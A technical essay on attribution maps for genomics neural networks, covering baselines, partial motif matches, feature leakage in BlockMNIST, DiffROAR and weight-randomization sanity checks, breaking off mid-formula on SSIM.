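Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT explain the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a baseline. *SSBlazer*, which describes a model of single-strand DNA breaks, states the usual requirement that the baseline be neutral, with a prediction close to zero. This requirement is easy to check, and baselines often don't meet it. Han and Kim's CTCF classifier, for example, averaged 0.596 on fully masked sequences.

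Integrated gradients also depends on the points between baseline and input. With an all-zero baseline, every point before the input is off the simplex, because the coordinates at each position add up to less than 1. The toy model's extra term then gives the third letter a spurious 0.5, as it did with gradient × input. With a second DNA sequence as the baseline, the path stays on the simplex, and the spurious contributions cancel when you add the four slots at each position.

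The path still runs through mixtures of letters, and the training data determine the function only at the corners of the simplex. Prakash and colleagues saw erratic outputs on such mixtures. They suspect this is why integrated gradients was sometimes worse at finding planted motifs than gradient × input, the simpler method it was meant to improve. Using 20 points along the path instead of 10 made almost no difference, so a coarse approximation of the integral was not the cause. They suggest curved paths, which had worked better for models of RNA splicing. The gradient correction can't solve this problem, because it removes only the part of the gradient that points off the simplex.

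DeepLIFT has no interpolation path, but its scores depend on the network's internal structure, so two networks that return the same output for every possible input can have different DeepLIFT maps. Integrated gradients gives two networks identical maps if their outputs agree on all inputs, including mixtures and off-simplex points. Networks that agree only on DNA sequences may still have different maps.

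Shuffled copies of the input are a popular baseline for DNA. Prakash and colleagues found that DeepLIFT located planted motifs consistently better with several dinucleotide-shuffled baselines than with baselines of all zeros or average letter frequencies, and that the benefit levelled off at about 20 shuffles. Shuffling destroyed the motifs in their inputs, so each score compared a sequence with motifs to one without them. If the input is itself a shuffled sequence, neither it nor the baseline contains a complete pattern, and the scores divide up the difference in output between two pattern-free sequences.

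The two shuffles from the previous section give an example of such a map. With its threshold at 4, the toy model outputs 1 for GGACTCATGCAG, which contains GACTC, and 0 for GACATCTGGCAG. Integrated gradients for the first sequence, with the second as baseline, gives 1/3 each to the G, A and C at positions two to four. The T and C at positions five and six get nothing because the baseline has the same letters there, even though replacing either of them would lower the output to 0. With an all-zero baseline, all five letters of GACTC get 1/5.

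Swapping the two sequences makes GACATCTGGCAG the input. The toy model outputs 0 on it, and positions two to four each get a total of −1/3. These negative scores come from the near-match in the baseline, not from anything in the input that suppresses the output. If the software reports only the slot for the letter present in the input, the scores disappear, because they belong to the baseline's letters.

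Averaging over many shuffles makes such accidents less visible, because any one position keeps its original letter in only some of the shuffles and usually gets some credit from the others. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* describes deliberately keeping parts of the baselines identical to the input. Its ten baselines shuffled only the stretches with known letters and left masked stretches unchanged, so those stretches automatically scored zero.

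Averaging over baselines does not remove their influence. On random sequences of 200 letters, the toy model's output is positive about 60% of the time, so the average output over shuffles is well above zero, and the scores for an input with an output of 0 have a negative total. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) includes expected gradients in its comparison because averaging over baselines drawn from real data already reduces the dependence on any one of them. But for a pattern-free DNA input, such baselines would contain real motifs, and many of the scores would reflect the motifs the input lacks. A map of a pattern-free input therefore needs to come with the output for the input, the average output for the baselines, and the spread between baselines.

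### Equally accurate models with different maps

Even with the same method and baseline, some networks produce much cleaner maps than others of the same accuracy. In *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022), Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks to recognise combinations of planted motifs in random sequences, and kept the 327 with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97. The networks differed in the function used in the first layer and in regularisation, which means training measures, such as adding noise to the inputs, meant to discourage needlessly complicated functions.

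For each network, they divided the average gradient score at the planted motifs by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. A ratio below 1 means the worst false peaks are higher than a typical motif score. Networks trained with input noise and a ReLU first layer, without batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations inside the network), had an average ratio of 0.94 and an average accuracy of 0.982. Networks trained with input noise, an exponential first layer and batch normalisation averaged 2.98 and 0.981. A researcher could therefore learn almost nothing about these networks' maps from their test accuracy. The lowest average ratio was 0.47, for ReLU networks trained on inputs altered to mislead them.

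Exponential first layers gave a higher average ratio than ReLU in all 13 comparisons matched for regularisation and batch normalisation. Nagai and colleagues explain this by proposing that strongly nonlinear functions amplify real signals and suppress the background. They attribute the wider problem to training for accuracy alone. A network can fit noise in its training data without predicting worse on held-out sequences, but the function becomes locally rough. Gradients pick up this roughness because they measure the local slope.

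The false peaks in this experiment occurred in random letters, so the same networks would probably also produce high peaks on pattern-free inputs. The experiment doesn't show how high those peaks would be, because every sequence contained motifs that may have affected the gradient elsewhere in the sequence.

Real data has no planted motifs from which to compute a ratio. Majdandzic and colleagues proposed measuring consistency across many maps instead, reasoning that real motifs recur and noise does not. Their first measure takes the highest-scoring tenth of positions in each map and tests whether some six-letter words occur there more often than in the sequences as a whole. The second averages corrected scores over three neighbouring letters and tests whether the resulting patterns form tight clusters.

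Both measures followed the general trend of the ratio, but they are less reliable for choosing between similar networks. In the published averages, the second measure, consistency, separates exponential from ReLU networks perfectly but often misranks networks within the ReLU group. For example, one ReLU setting with a ratio of 1.57 has a consistency of 0.230, while another with a ratio of 0.78 has a consistency of 0.410. Majdandzic and colleagues also acknowledge that a network that learns a few motifs well can score higher than one that learns many.

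They then applied the measures to 26 existing networks that predict chromatin accessibility, and again the most accurate networks did not have the most consistent maps. The network whose predictions correlated best with measured accessibility, at 0.686, scored 0.257 for consistency on the second measure, while another with a correlation of 0.596 scored 0.529.

Some methods produce maps that vary less between training runs. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, which tested models of human genetic variants, plain gradient maps varied three to four times as much across five trained models as maps from DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. Low variation is useful, but it doesn't show that the maps are right, since an unsuitable baseline can distort all five models' maps in the same way.

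Choosing an architecture that produces cleaner maps is possible only when training a new model. For an existing model, a noisy map may accurately reflect a rough function.

### Comparing the methods

Methods often disagree even on real binding sites. In Zhou and colleagues' audit, the average rank correlation between any two of five methods was below 0.4. The table leaves out guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed in the original sanity checks when random weights replaced the trained ones.

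| Method | What it needs | What it misses | How failure shows on a pattern-free input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | One gradient per sequence | Features whose effect has levelled off | High scores vanish when the mean over the four letters is subtracted |
| Corrected gradient | The same gradient, with all four letters kept | Features whose effect has levelled off; the full effect of a substitution where the function curves | Mutagenesis does not reproduce the high scores |
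| Integrated gradients | A baseline and about 10–20 gradients for each baseline | Letters shared with the baseline | The map changes with the baseline, or outputs along the path leave the range between the two ends |
| DeepLIFT | One or more baselines and access to the network's internal activations | Letters shared with the baseline | The map changes with the baseline, or differs between networks with identical outputs |
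| In silico mutagenesis | Three model runs per letter | Features with a backup copy; effects that need two changes at once | The map is almost flat although the output is high |

For a sequence of 200 letters, mutagenesis takes 600 model runs. Integrated gradients with 20 shuffled baselines and 20 points on each path takes 400 gradients, and DeepLIFT with the same baselines takes 20 backward passes. The corrected gradient takes one backward pass, so it is the practical choice for screening thousands of pattern-free sequences. The highest-scoring sequences can then go through mutagenesis.

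Comparing the results helps locate the source of a high score. If the score disappears after the mean is subtracted, it came from the off-simplex part of the gradient. If the score remains but no substitution at that position changes the output much, either the gradient at the input poorly predicted the effect of real substitutions, or another part of the sequence compensates for the lost letter. Changing two letters at once can help distinguish these cases. If mutagenesis confirms the score, the model does respond to that letter, and the next step is to check whether the letter belongs to a partial match.

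## Reading the response to a partial match

When mutagenesis confirms an attribution score, the score often comes from a partial match to a learned pattern. For the toy model, we can calculate by hand what each method returns for a partial match.

### One letter short of the pattern

In the sequence GCATGACACAGG, the best window is TGACAC, which matches TGACTC except at the fifth position, where it has an A instead of a T. The best count m is therefore 5, and no other window has more than two matching letters. A random sequence of 200 letters would usually have several windows with four matching letters, but these stay below the thresholds used here and hardly affect the results.

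Write p₁ to p₆ for the letters of TGACTC. The count for the window that starts at position w is

s_w = x(w, p₁) + x(w+1, p₂) + … + x(w+5, p₆)

where each term is 1 if the sequence has the pattern's letter at that position and 0 if it doesn't.

With b = 4.5, the output, max(0, m − b), is 0.5. Since it is above zero, it rises one for one with the count of the best window, which is the sum of six slots. The gradient is therefore 1 for those six slots and 0 for all others. One of the six, the T slot at the fifth position, holds a 0, but it gets the same score as the other five because the derivative of a sum doesn't depend on the values of its terms. A plot of the gradient for all four letters at each position shows TGACTC, which is not in the sequence.

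Gradient × input gives 1 to each of the five matching letters and 0 to the A. Subtracting the mean over the four letters changes these scores to 0.75 and −0.25. The negative score suggests the A is a poor choice, but a plot of only the letters present would not show which letter is better. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with an all-zero baseline, give each matching letter 0.1.

In silico mutagenesis gives different numbers. Replacing any matching letter lowers the count to 4 and the output to 0, a loss of 0.5. The gradient predicts a loss of 1 because it doesn't account for the output stopping at zero. Changing the A to a T completes the pattern and raises the output to 1.5, a gain of 1. Changing it to C or G doesn't change the output.

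If we raise the threshold to 5.5, the output and the gradient at every slot are 0. Changing the A to a T still raises the output to 0.5, so the mutagenesis map has exactly one nonzero entry. If we instead keep the A and replace the last C of the window with a G, the sequence becomes GCATGACAGAGG and the best match falls to four. No single substitution can then bring the count above 5.5, so both maps are zero everywhere.

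| Threshold | Letters right in the best window | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Best single substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | All six letters of TGACTC | The five letters present | Gain of 1.0 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 0 | Blank | Blank | Gain of 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 0 | Blank | Blank | No change |

In the last case, the model responds only if both wrong letters change at once. A sequence of 200 letters has 179,100 possible double substitutions, and only a few would complete the pattern.

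### Visible patterns and blank maps

As the first row of the table shows, a gradient map can show a complete pattern that the model would respond to but the sequence doesn't contain. Comparing the map with the sequence letter by letter reveals the difference. Gradient × input leaves out the missing letter, but it exaggerates the match in another way. With b = 4.5, its scores add up to 5 for the partial match, where the output is 0.5, and to 6 for a complete TGACTC, where the output is 1.5.

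Shrikumar and colleagues measured this exaggeration in their GATA1 and TAL1 network by comparing the total score of each stretch with its log-odds, a measure of how much better the stretch fits the motif than the background. With gradient × input, the total jumped at a log-odds of about 7 and then differed little between weaker and stronger matches. DeepLIFT's scores rose more gradually.

A map can also show a clear pattern that doesn't matter in the data. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) describes a simulated network that used some motifs with no effect on the quantity it was meant to predict. Their maps were as clean as those of motifs that did have an effect, and only a statistical test against the data distinguished the two groups.

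The other two rows show that a blank map is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing. A model with b = 7 can never respond to anything, because the count never exceeds 6. On GCATGACAGAGG, it gives the same output, gradient and mutagenesis map as the model with b = 5.5, which does respond to TGACTC. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result for methods that are complete (their scores add up to the difference in output) and linear (the map for a sum of models is the sum of their maps). With such methods, a score of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to a feature, and a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output.

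*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) points out that a gradient can also be blank because the response has levelled off. The output helps tell the two cases apart, since it is low below the threshold and high once the response has levelled off.

Real models can have learned a lot that their low output on random DNA doesn't reveal. In *Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*, Taskiran, Spanier and colleagues (2023) started with 6,000 random sequences of 500 letters. They used DeepFlyBrain, a network that predicts which cell types in the fruit fly brain have a given stretch of DNA accessible. Its scores on the random sequences were close to 0 for Kenyon cells, a type of neuron. At each of 15 steps, they tried every single-letter substitution in each sequence and kept the one that raised the score most. By the end, most scores were close to 1, and only 3% of the sequences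 were still below 0.5. Ten of the 13 evolved sequences they inserted into flies switched on a test gene in Kenyon cells, so the search had built biologically meaningful patterns.

The same search would get stuck on GCATGACAGAGG with b = 5.5, because no first step improves the output. DeepFlyBrain's scores near zero evidently still varied enough to guide the search. Small differences in a trained network's output are therefore worth recording, even if they would look like zero on a plot.

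### Several patterns at once

Suppose a model adds up its responses to ten unrelated six-letter patterns, each with a threshold of 4.5. In 200 random letters, each pattern has roughly a 60% chance of matching somewhere with at least five letters correct. The gradient would show about six of the ten patterns in full, even though nearly two thirds of such sequences contain no complete copy of any pattern.

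Two similar patterns can look like one in a saliency map. If the model responds to both TGACTC and TGACGC, the window TGACAC is one letter short of each. The gradient is 2 for the five letters the patterns share, and 1 for both T and G at the fifth position. A reader could take this for one flexible pattern that accepts either letter. On this sequence, a model with two patterns is indistinguishable from a model with one flexible pattern, because changing the fifth letter to T or G raises the output by the same amount.

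Partial matches to the same pattern can also add up, so a high output on a pattern-free input doesn't have to come from one nearly complete pattern. The toy model keeps only its best window, but many networks combine evidence from the whole sequence. If the toy model summed max(0, s_w − 4.5) over all windows, three windows with five letters right would produce an output of 1.5, the same as one complete TGACTC. Koo and colleagues saw this effect in a network trained on the RNA-binding protein RBFOX1, whose motif is UGCAUG. One intact motif produced a high score, but so did a sequence whose best match had two wrong letters, because it contained several weaker sites.

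Some learned patterns lower the output, so a low output doesn't necessarily mean that the input has no learned patterns. The contribution maps of Taskiran and colleagues' random sequences showed several short sites with negative scores, which resembled the binding sites of repressors, proteins that switch genes off. The first substitutions in the search tended to destroy these sites, and the most effective ones created an activator site at the same time. The sequences that stayed below 0.5 mostly had more repressor sites than the others.

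### When the model needs two patterns together

A second toy model requires both TGACTC and AGATAA. It computes a response to each, a₁ = max(0, m₁ − 4.5) and a₂ = max(0, m₂ − 4.5), and outputs the smaller of the two. For a sequence with a complete TGACTC and, elsewhere, AGATCA as the best match to AGATAA, a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.5, and the output is 0.5.

The gradient is 1 for all six letters of the incomplete AGATAA and zero for the complete TGACTC, because a₂ is smaller than a₁ and a small change in a₁ doesn't affect the output. Mutating one letter of TGACTC also has no effect on the output, because it lowers a₁ only to 0.5. Mutating two brings the output to 0. If the best match to AGATAA had only four letters right, the output would be 0 and the gradient would be zero everywhere, including over the complete TGACTC. A model can therefore fail to respond to a pattern it has learned when only that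 pattern is planted in a random sequence.

Shrikumar and colleagues show that gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule give the credit for the minimum of two inputs to the smaller one. Their RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and would split the 0.5 evenly between the two patterns. In their trained network, gradient × input, integrated gradients and the basic rule occasionally missed TAL1 when the task required both TAL1 and GATA1.

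On inputs without learned patterns, RevealCancel can assign importance to weak matches that never reach a detector's threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by using RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer, which combines the detected motifs, and keeping the basic rule in the convolutional layers that detect them.

No choice of rule removes the problem entirely. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) examines whether the scores of any set of features can add up to the change in output from removing that set. It proves that the methods it studies can do this for sets of every size only if the model behaves linearly. One score per feature cannot record how features interact. Taskiran and colleagues measured such an interaction directly by inserting activator sites into 2,000 random sequences. Sites for the proteins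 Eyeless and Mef2 together raised the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Hypothetical importance

To see the missing letters, researchers use *hypothetical importance*, an estimate of the score each absent letter would get if it were at a given position. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as an extra input to TF-MoDISco, a program that collects high-scoring stretches from many sequences and groups them into motifs. The paper compares it to an autocomplete of the sequence.

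For gradient × input, the hypothetical importance is the gradient itself, including its values for the absent letters. DeepLIFT gives each slot a multiplier, which is the slot's contribution divided by its difference from the baseline. The hypothetical score is the current multiplier times the difference that the new letter would have. *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* obtains similar scores from a form of integrated gradients by skipping the last step, which would remove the absent letters' scores.

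These estimates assume that the gradient or multiplier would stay about the same after the substitution. For TGACAC with b = 4.5, the gradient gives the missing T a hypothetical score of 1, and gradient × input also gives it 1 after the substitution. DeepLIFT gives it a hypothetical score of 0.1, but the actual score after the substitution is 0.25, because six letters then share an output of 1.5. With b = 5.5, both methods give the T a hypothetical score of 0, even though it would get a positive score after the substitution. Like the gradient, the autocomplete works only if the existing letters already bring the model above its threshold.

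On pattern-free inputs, hypothetical importance is useful for finding candidate patterns but easy to misread. Random sequences that each lack a different letter of TGACTC can all produce the complete motif in their hypothetical scores. Someone who sees only the combined motif might conclude that the sequences contained it. Showing the actual letters beside the hypothetical scores prevents that mistake.

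### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

In the toy model, the gradient shows nothing unless a partial match is present, but some networks' gradients mark places that hold nothing resembling the pattern. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, studied this with BlockMNIST, a dataset in which each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The *signal block* contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The *null block* contains a square with lines across it and has no information about the class. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

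Standard networks and adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered slightly to cause errors, both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left the predicted class unchanged on almost every image. Even so, the standard networks' gradients marked both the digit and the null block, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients marked only the digit.

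Shah and colleagues proposed that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in *other* images, and called this *feature leakage*. To test the idea, they made BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images marked only the digit. The researchers also measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell in the null block. It was much larger for standard networks trained on BlockMNIST than for adversarially trained networks or for standard networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top. The maps showed the same contrast with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

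Leakage also occurs with methods other than plain gradients. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all marked the null block when applied to standard networks trained on BlockMNIST. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in output, without using derivatives, so derivatives can't be the only cause of leakage.

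### Why a network can leak

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage can arise. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, chosen at random, and the rest are zero. The label is the sign of the nonzero number. A network can solve this task by adding up the first five numbers, without recording which was nonzero. The derivative of a sum is the same for each of its terms, so the gradient is the same at all five positions.

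Shah and colleagues prove that this can happen in a network with one hidden layer. Their theorem covers inputs with d blocks, where the signal appears in one of the first d/2 and every block has a little noise. It concerns max-margin classifiers, which separate the classes by the widest possible margin for a network of limited total weight. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent, if it converges, ends at such a classifier in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. They prove that at least one max-margin classifier has a gradient that, for every input, is the same nonzero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and zero on the others. They don't prove that every max-margin classifier has this property, or that a finite network reaches one, but their experiment with 10,000 hidden units showed the predicted equal weights.

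Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that, for data made up of separate clusters, gradient descent from small initial weights makes each hidden unit's weights an average of several clusters' features. They were studying why small malicious changes to inputs fool networks, but such weights would also make a gradient show features from clusters the input doesn't belong to. When they trained a network to tell the individual clusters apart, it learned the features separately.

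Shah and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that each hidden unit in an adversarially trained network responds to one position, and only if the signal there exceeds a third of its full strength. The gradient would then be zero at the empty positions, as the toy model's gradient is below its threshold. Adversarial training may not help with DNA, however, since networks trained this way had the worst ratio of motif scores to false peaks in Majdandzic and colleagues' comparison.

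### DiffROAR

BlockMNIST is artificial, so Shah and colleagues also needed a test for ordinary photographs, where nobody knows which pixels matter to the model. Their test, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set the other pixels to zero.
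3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the bottom-k% copy from the accuracy on the top-k% copy.

A positive result means the high-scoring pixels carry more information about the class, and a random ranking gives zero on average. New networks are necessary because the original was not trained on images with most of their pixels missing. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent across designs and datasets.

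For standard networks, the result was positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and close to zero on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, two sets of everyday photographs, it was negative when k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, the result was positive on all four datasets. On SVHN with k at 10%, their results were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than those of standard networks.

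DiffROAR depends on the new networks learning the same features as the original. It measures how informative the pixels are to a new network, but the original may have used them differently. It also can't rank features that all carry the same information. A negative result shows that the gradients rank pixels badly, but not that leakage is the reason. The argument for leakage comes from BlockMNIST, where the location of the digit is known.

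### An error, or an answer to a different question?

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that leakage seems natural in hindsight. Drawing part of a digit in the null block could change the output, and the gradient measures the effect of small changes. But they object that people use attribution maps to find which parts of an image mattered for its prediction. Someone who sees a bright null block will probably conclude that the square patch mattered.

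Results on BlockMNIST-Top support the view that the gradient describes possible changes. Networks trained on it classified only about 55% of images correctly when the digit was at the bottom, so they had barely learned to use a digit there, and their gradients left the bottom block unmarked. Networks trained on ordinary BlockMNIST had learned to use digits in both places, and their gradients marked both blocks. Those marks correctly show where a digit would affect the output, but they mislead a reader who wants to know what produced a particular output.

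The occlusion maps complicate this view. Covering a patch removes something in the image, so a marked null block suggests that the square did affect the output. Blanking the null block almost never changed the predicted class, but the class score can shift without changing the prediction. Some of the leakage may reflect a real, if small, dependence on the square.

Later work treats all feature leakage as a fault in the model. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses BlockMNIST to measure how much a model relies on irrelevant features. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artifacts, whereas the original claim was about gradients. They edited a network's weights so that a corrupted image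 produced the same internal activations as a cleaned version. With one cleaned image, their leakage measure fell from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.03%.

The edit shows that a network can classify the digits almost as well with less leakage, but not that the original network's decisions depended on the null block. The blanking test suggests that they rarely did. Recording each class's score before and after blanking, instead of only the predicted class, would measure the dependence directly.

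The same distinction applies to random DNA. If the binding sites in the training data usually lie near the centre of the sequence, a network might mark the centre of a random sequence whatever letters are there. Shifting the sequence by 20 letters should move the marks caused by a partial match, but not those caused by this kind of leakage. Comparing maps of many random inputs would also reveal the leakage, since chance matches occur in different places.

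### From the map to the next test

The table lists common results on a pattern-free input, the explanations they leave open, and a test that helps to choose between them.

| On the map | Possible readings | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient spells out a complete pattern, but the sequence lacks one of its letters | A partial match above the threshold | Substitute the missing letter and check that the output rises |
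| Most letters of a pattern have high scores, with a gap or a negative score between them | A partial match; a pattern with a position where the letter doesn't matter | Try all three other letters at the gap |
| Two letters have high scores at the same position | One flexible pattern; two similar patterns | Plant each version in other backgrounds and compare the responses |
| The map is blank and the output is low | No close match; a missing partner pattern; a repressing pattern; nothing learned | Try all single substitutions, then plant suspected patterns alone and in pairs |
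| The gradient is blank and the output is high | A response that has levelled off; a response that doesn't depend on the letters | Change several letters at once, or use integrated gradients with a baseline that has a low output |
| A short stretch has negative scores | A match to a pattern that lowers the output; a near-match in the baseline | Mutate the stretch and check whether the output rises, then change the baseline |
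| A partial match has high scores, but a known complete pattern has none | The model needs both, and the weaker match limits the output; the model ignores the complete pattern | Change two or more letters of the complete pattern at once |
| The same place has high scores in every input, whatever its letters | Feature leakage; an effect of position or of the sequence's ends | Shift the sequence, then replace the letters at that place |

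## Keeping the input and changing the model

A high score on an input without learned patterns can come from what the model learned, the input's own structure, the network's architecture or the attribution method. Recomputing the map for the same input with a different model helps separate these sources. If the high scores remain after random numbers replace the learned weights, learning did not produce them.

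### Five models and two kinds of input

The comparison needs five networks with the same architecture. The first is the trained model, and the second is a copy with random weights. The third is trained on the same inputs with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. The fourth is trained on a different task, such as recognising another protein's binding sites. The fifth is trained on the original task with a new random seed, as a reference for how much two maps differ when both models have learned the same thing.

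Every model gets the same pairs of inputs. Each pair consists of a random sequence without a complete pattern and the same sequence with the pattern planted in it. The table shows how to interpret high scores that appear in both the trained model's map and another model's map.

| The same high scores appear with | At a planted pattern | On the pattern-free sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The pattern stands out without any training, for example by its mix of letters, or the method ignores the weights | The scores come from the letters, the sequence's ends, the architecture or the method, and are no evidence of a partial match |
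| Shuffled labels | The scores don't depend on the link between pattern and label | The network responds to something common in the training sequences, whatever their labels |
| Another task | Both tasks use the pattern, or something that comes with it, such as GC content | Both models learned a similar feature, or both extrapolate in the same way |
| A second training run | The expected result for a learned pattern | The response is repeatable, but it may still come from the architecture |

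The two columns can give different results. Random weights may remove the high scores at the planted pattern but leave those in the rest of the sequence. In that case, the method can show a learned pattern, but its background peaks don't come from what the model learned. Someone who tested only sequences with planted patterns would see the high scores at the pattern disappear and probably conclude that the method had passed.

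In the toy model with b = 4.5, gradient × input marks five letters of the near-match TGACAC in GCATGACACAGG. If six random letters, say ACATTG, replace the model's pattern, the best window matches only four letters, so the output is 0 and the map is blank, as it should be, because the marks came from the original pattern. A model trained for another task, with the pattern CACAGG, outputs 1.5 and marks the last six letters. The sequence happens to contain this second model's pattern, so the scan for accidental patterns has to cover every model in the comparison.

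### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of control for image classifiers, using two tests. In the first, they randomized the network's weights layer by layer, from output to input, and computed a new map after each step. This *cascading randomization* took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others trained, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST.

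The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. For a network trained on X-rays of children's bones, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps from the trained network and an entirely random one.

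In maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the signs of the scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, the networks then did no better than guessing. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the researchers argue, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Gradient × input and integrated gradients maps again kept the digit's shape, although the signs of their scores changed, and the researchers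 thought an analyst could conceivably mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

### What counts as a similar map

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity between maps. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the positions in each map by score and compares the rankings, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

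Ignoring the signs of the scores can greatly change the rank correlation between two maps. Suppose an object of four pixels sits on a blank background. One network scores the pixels +1, −1, +1, −1, another scores them +1, +1, −1, −1, and both give the background zero. The rank correlation is 0 with signed scores but 1 with absolute values, because the two maps are then identical. This explains the mixed result for integrated gradients and gradient × input, whose maps kept the object's location but not the direction of each pixel's effect. For DNA, the sign shows whether a letter raises or lowers the output, so the signed comparison is usually the relevant one.

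To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared random noise with gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero, so the measures do not automatically give high values, at least when one of the two maps is strong noise.

### Why an untrained network outlines objects

Adebayo and colleagues use a single-layer network to explain why some attribution maps resemble the output of an edge detector. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights through which that pixel reaches the active ReLUs around it. Even with untrained weights, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel in a uniform area, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it.

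In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the cascade on another ImageNet classifier, VGG-16, and found that several other methods that modify the backward pass share guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the upper layers. They cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that applies when such methods keep only positive contributions. These methods pass a score back through each layer by multiplying by a matrix, and a long product of matrices without negative entries tends towards rank one. The result then has nearly the same direction whatever vector started at the top, so the map can't reflect much of what the upper layers do.

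An untrained network can produce a regular map even of random DNA, which has no outlines. With a six-letter filter and no padding at the ends, six windows cover a letter in the middle of the sequence, but only one covers the first letter. If the weights are independent random numbers, typical scores in the middle will be about √6 ≈ 2.4 times as large as at the very ends. Maps from a trained network of the same design may show a similar drop toward the ends, and the untrained network's map shows how much of that drop to expect from the architecture alone.

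### When the object is the only thing in the picture

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld object that the choice of images may have determined the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A good map of the trained network should mark the digit, and a map of a random network may well mark it too, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then be similar even if the method described both networks perfectly. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images are used to test the maps.

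They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. For the same image, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the digit when applied to the first network and the added shape when applied to the second. They also put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label depending on only one of them. For a network fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy on these pairs, scores were high only on the relevant picture, while for a random network they were high on both.

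These results refute the strongest reading of the original test, that guided backpropagation maps are independent of the model. As Yona and Greenfeld say, the test's main principle still holds: nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of it. But they argue that this requirement may be too weak to choose between methods, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation met it on the new tasks. Guided backpropagation's insensitivity to upper layers is also compatible with their findings, because their trained and random networks differed in the lower layers too.

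For DNA, the confounder matters more for planted patterns than for pattern-free sequences. A GC-rich motif in an AT-rich background resembles a digit on a black background, and a random network's attributions might highlight it. In uniform random letters, no stretch stands out except by chance. A direct DNA equivalent of the two-object task would be to plant the motifs of GATA1 and TAL1 in the same sequence, train a separate network to detect each, and check that the high scores move from one motif to the other.

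### Noise that passes the test

A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps made of random noise get almost ideal results when SSIM is the measure. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

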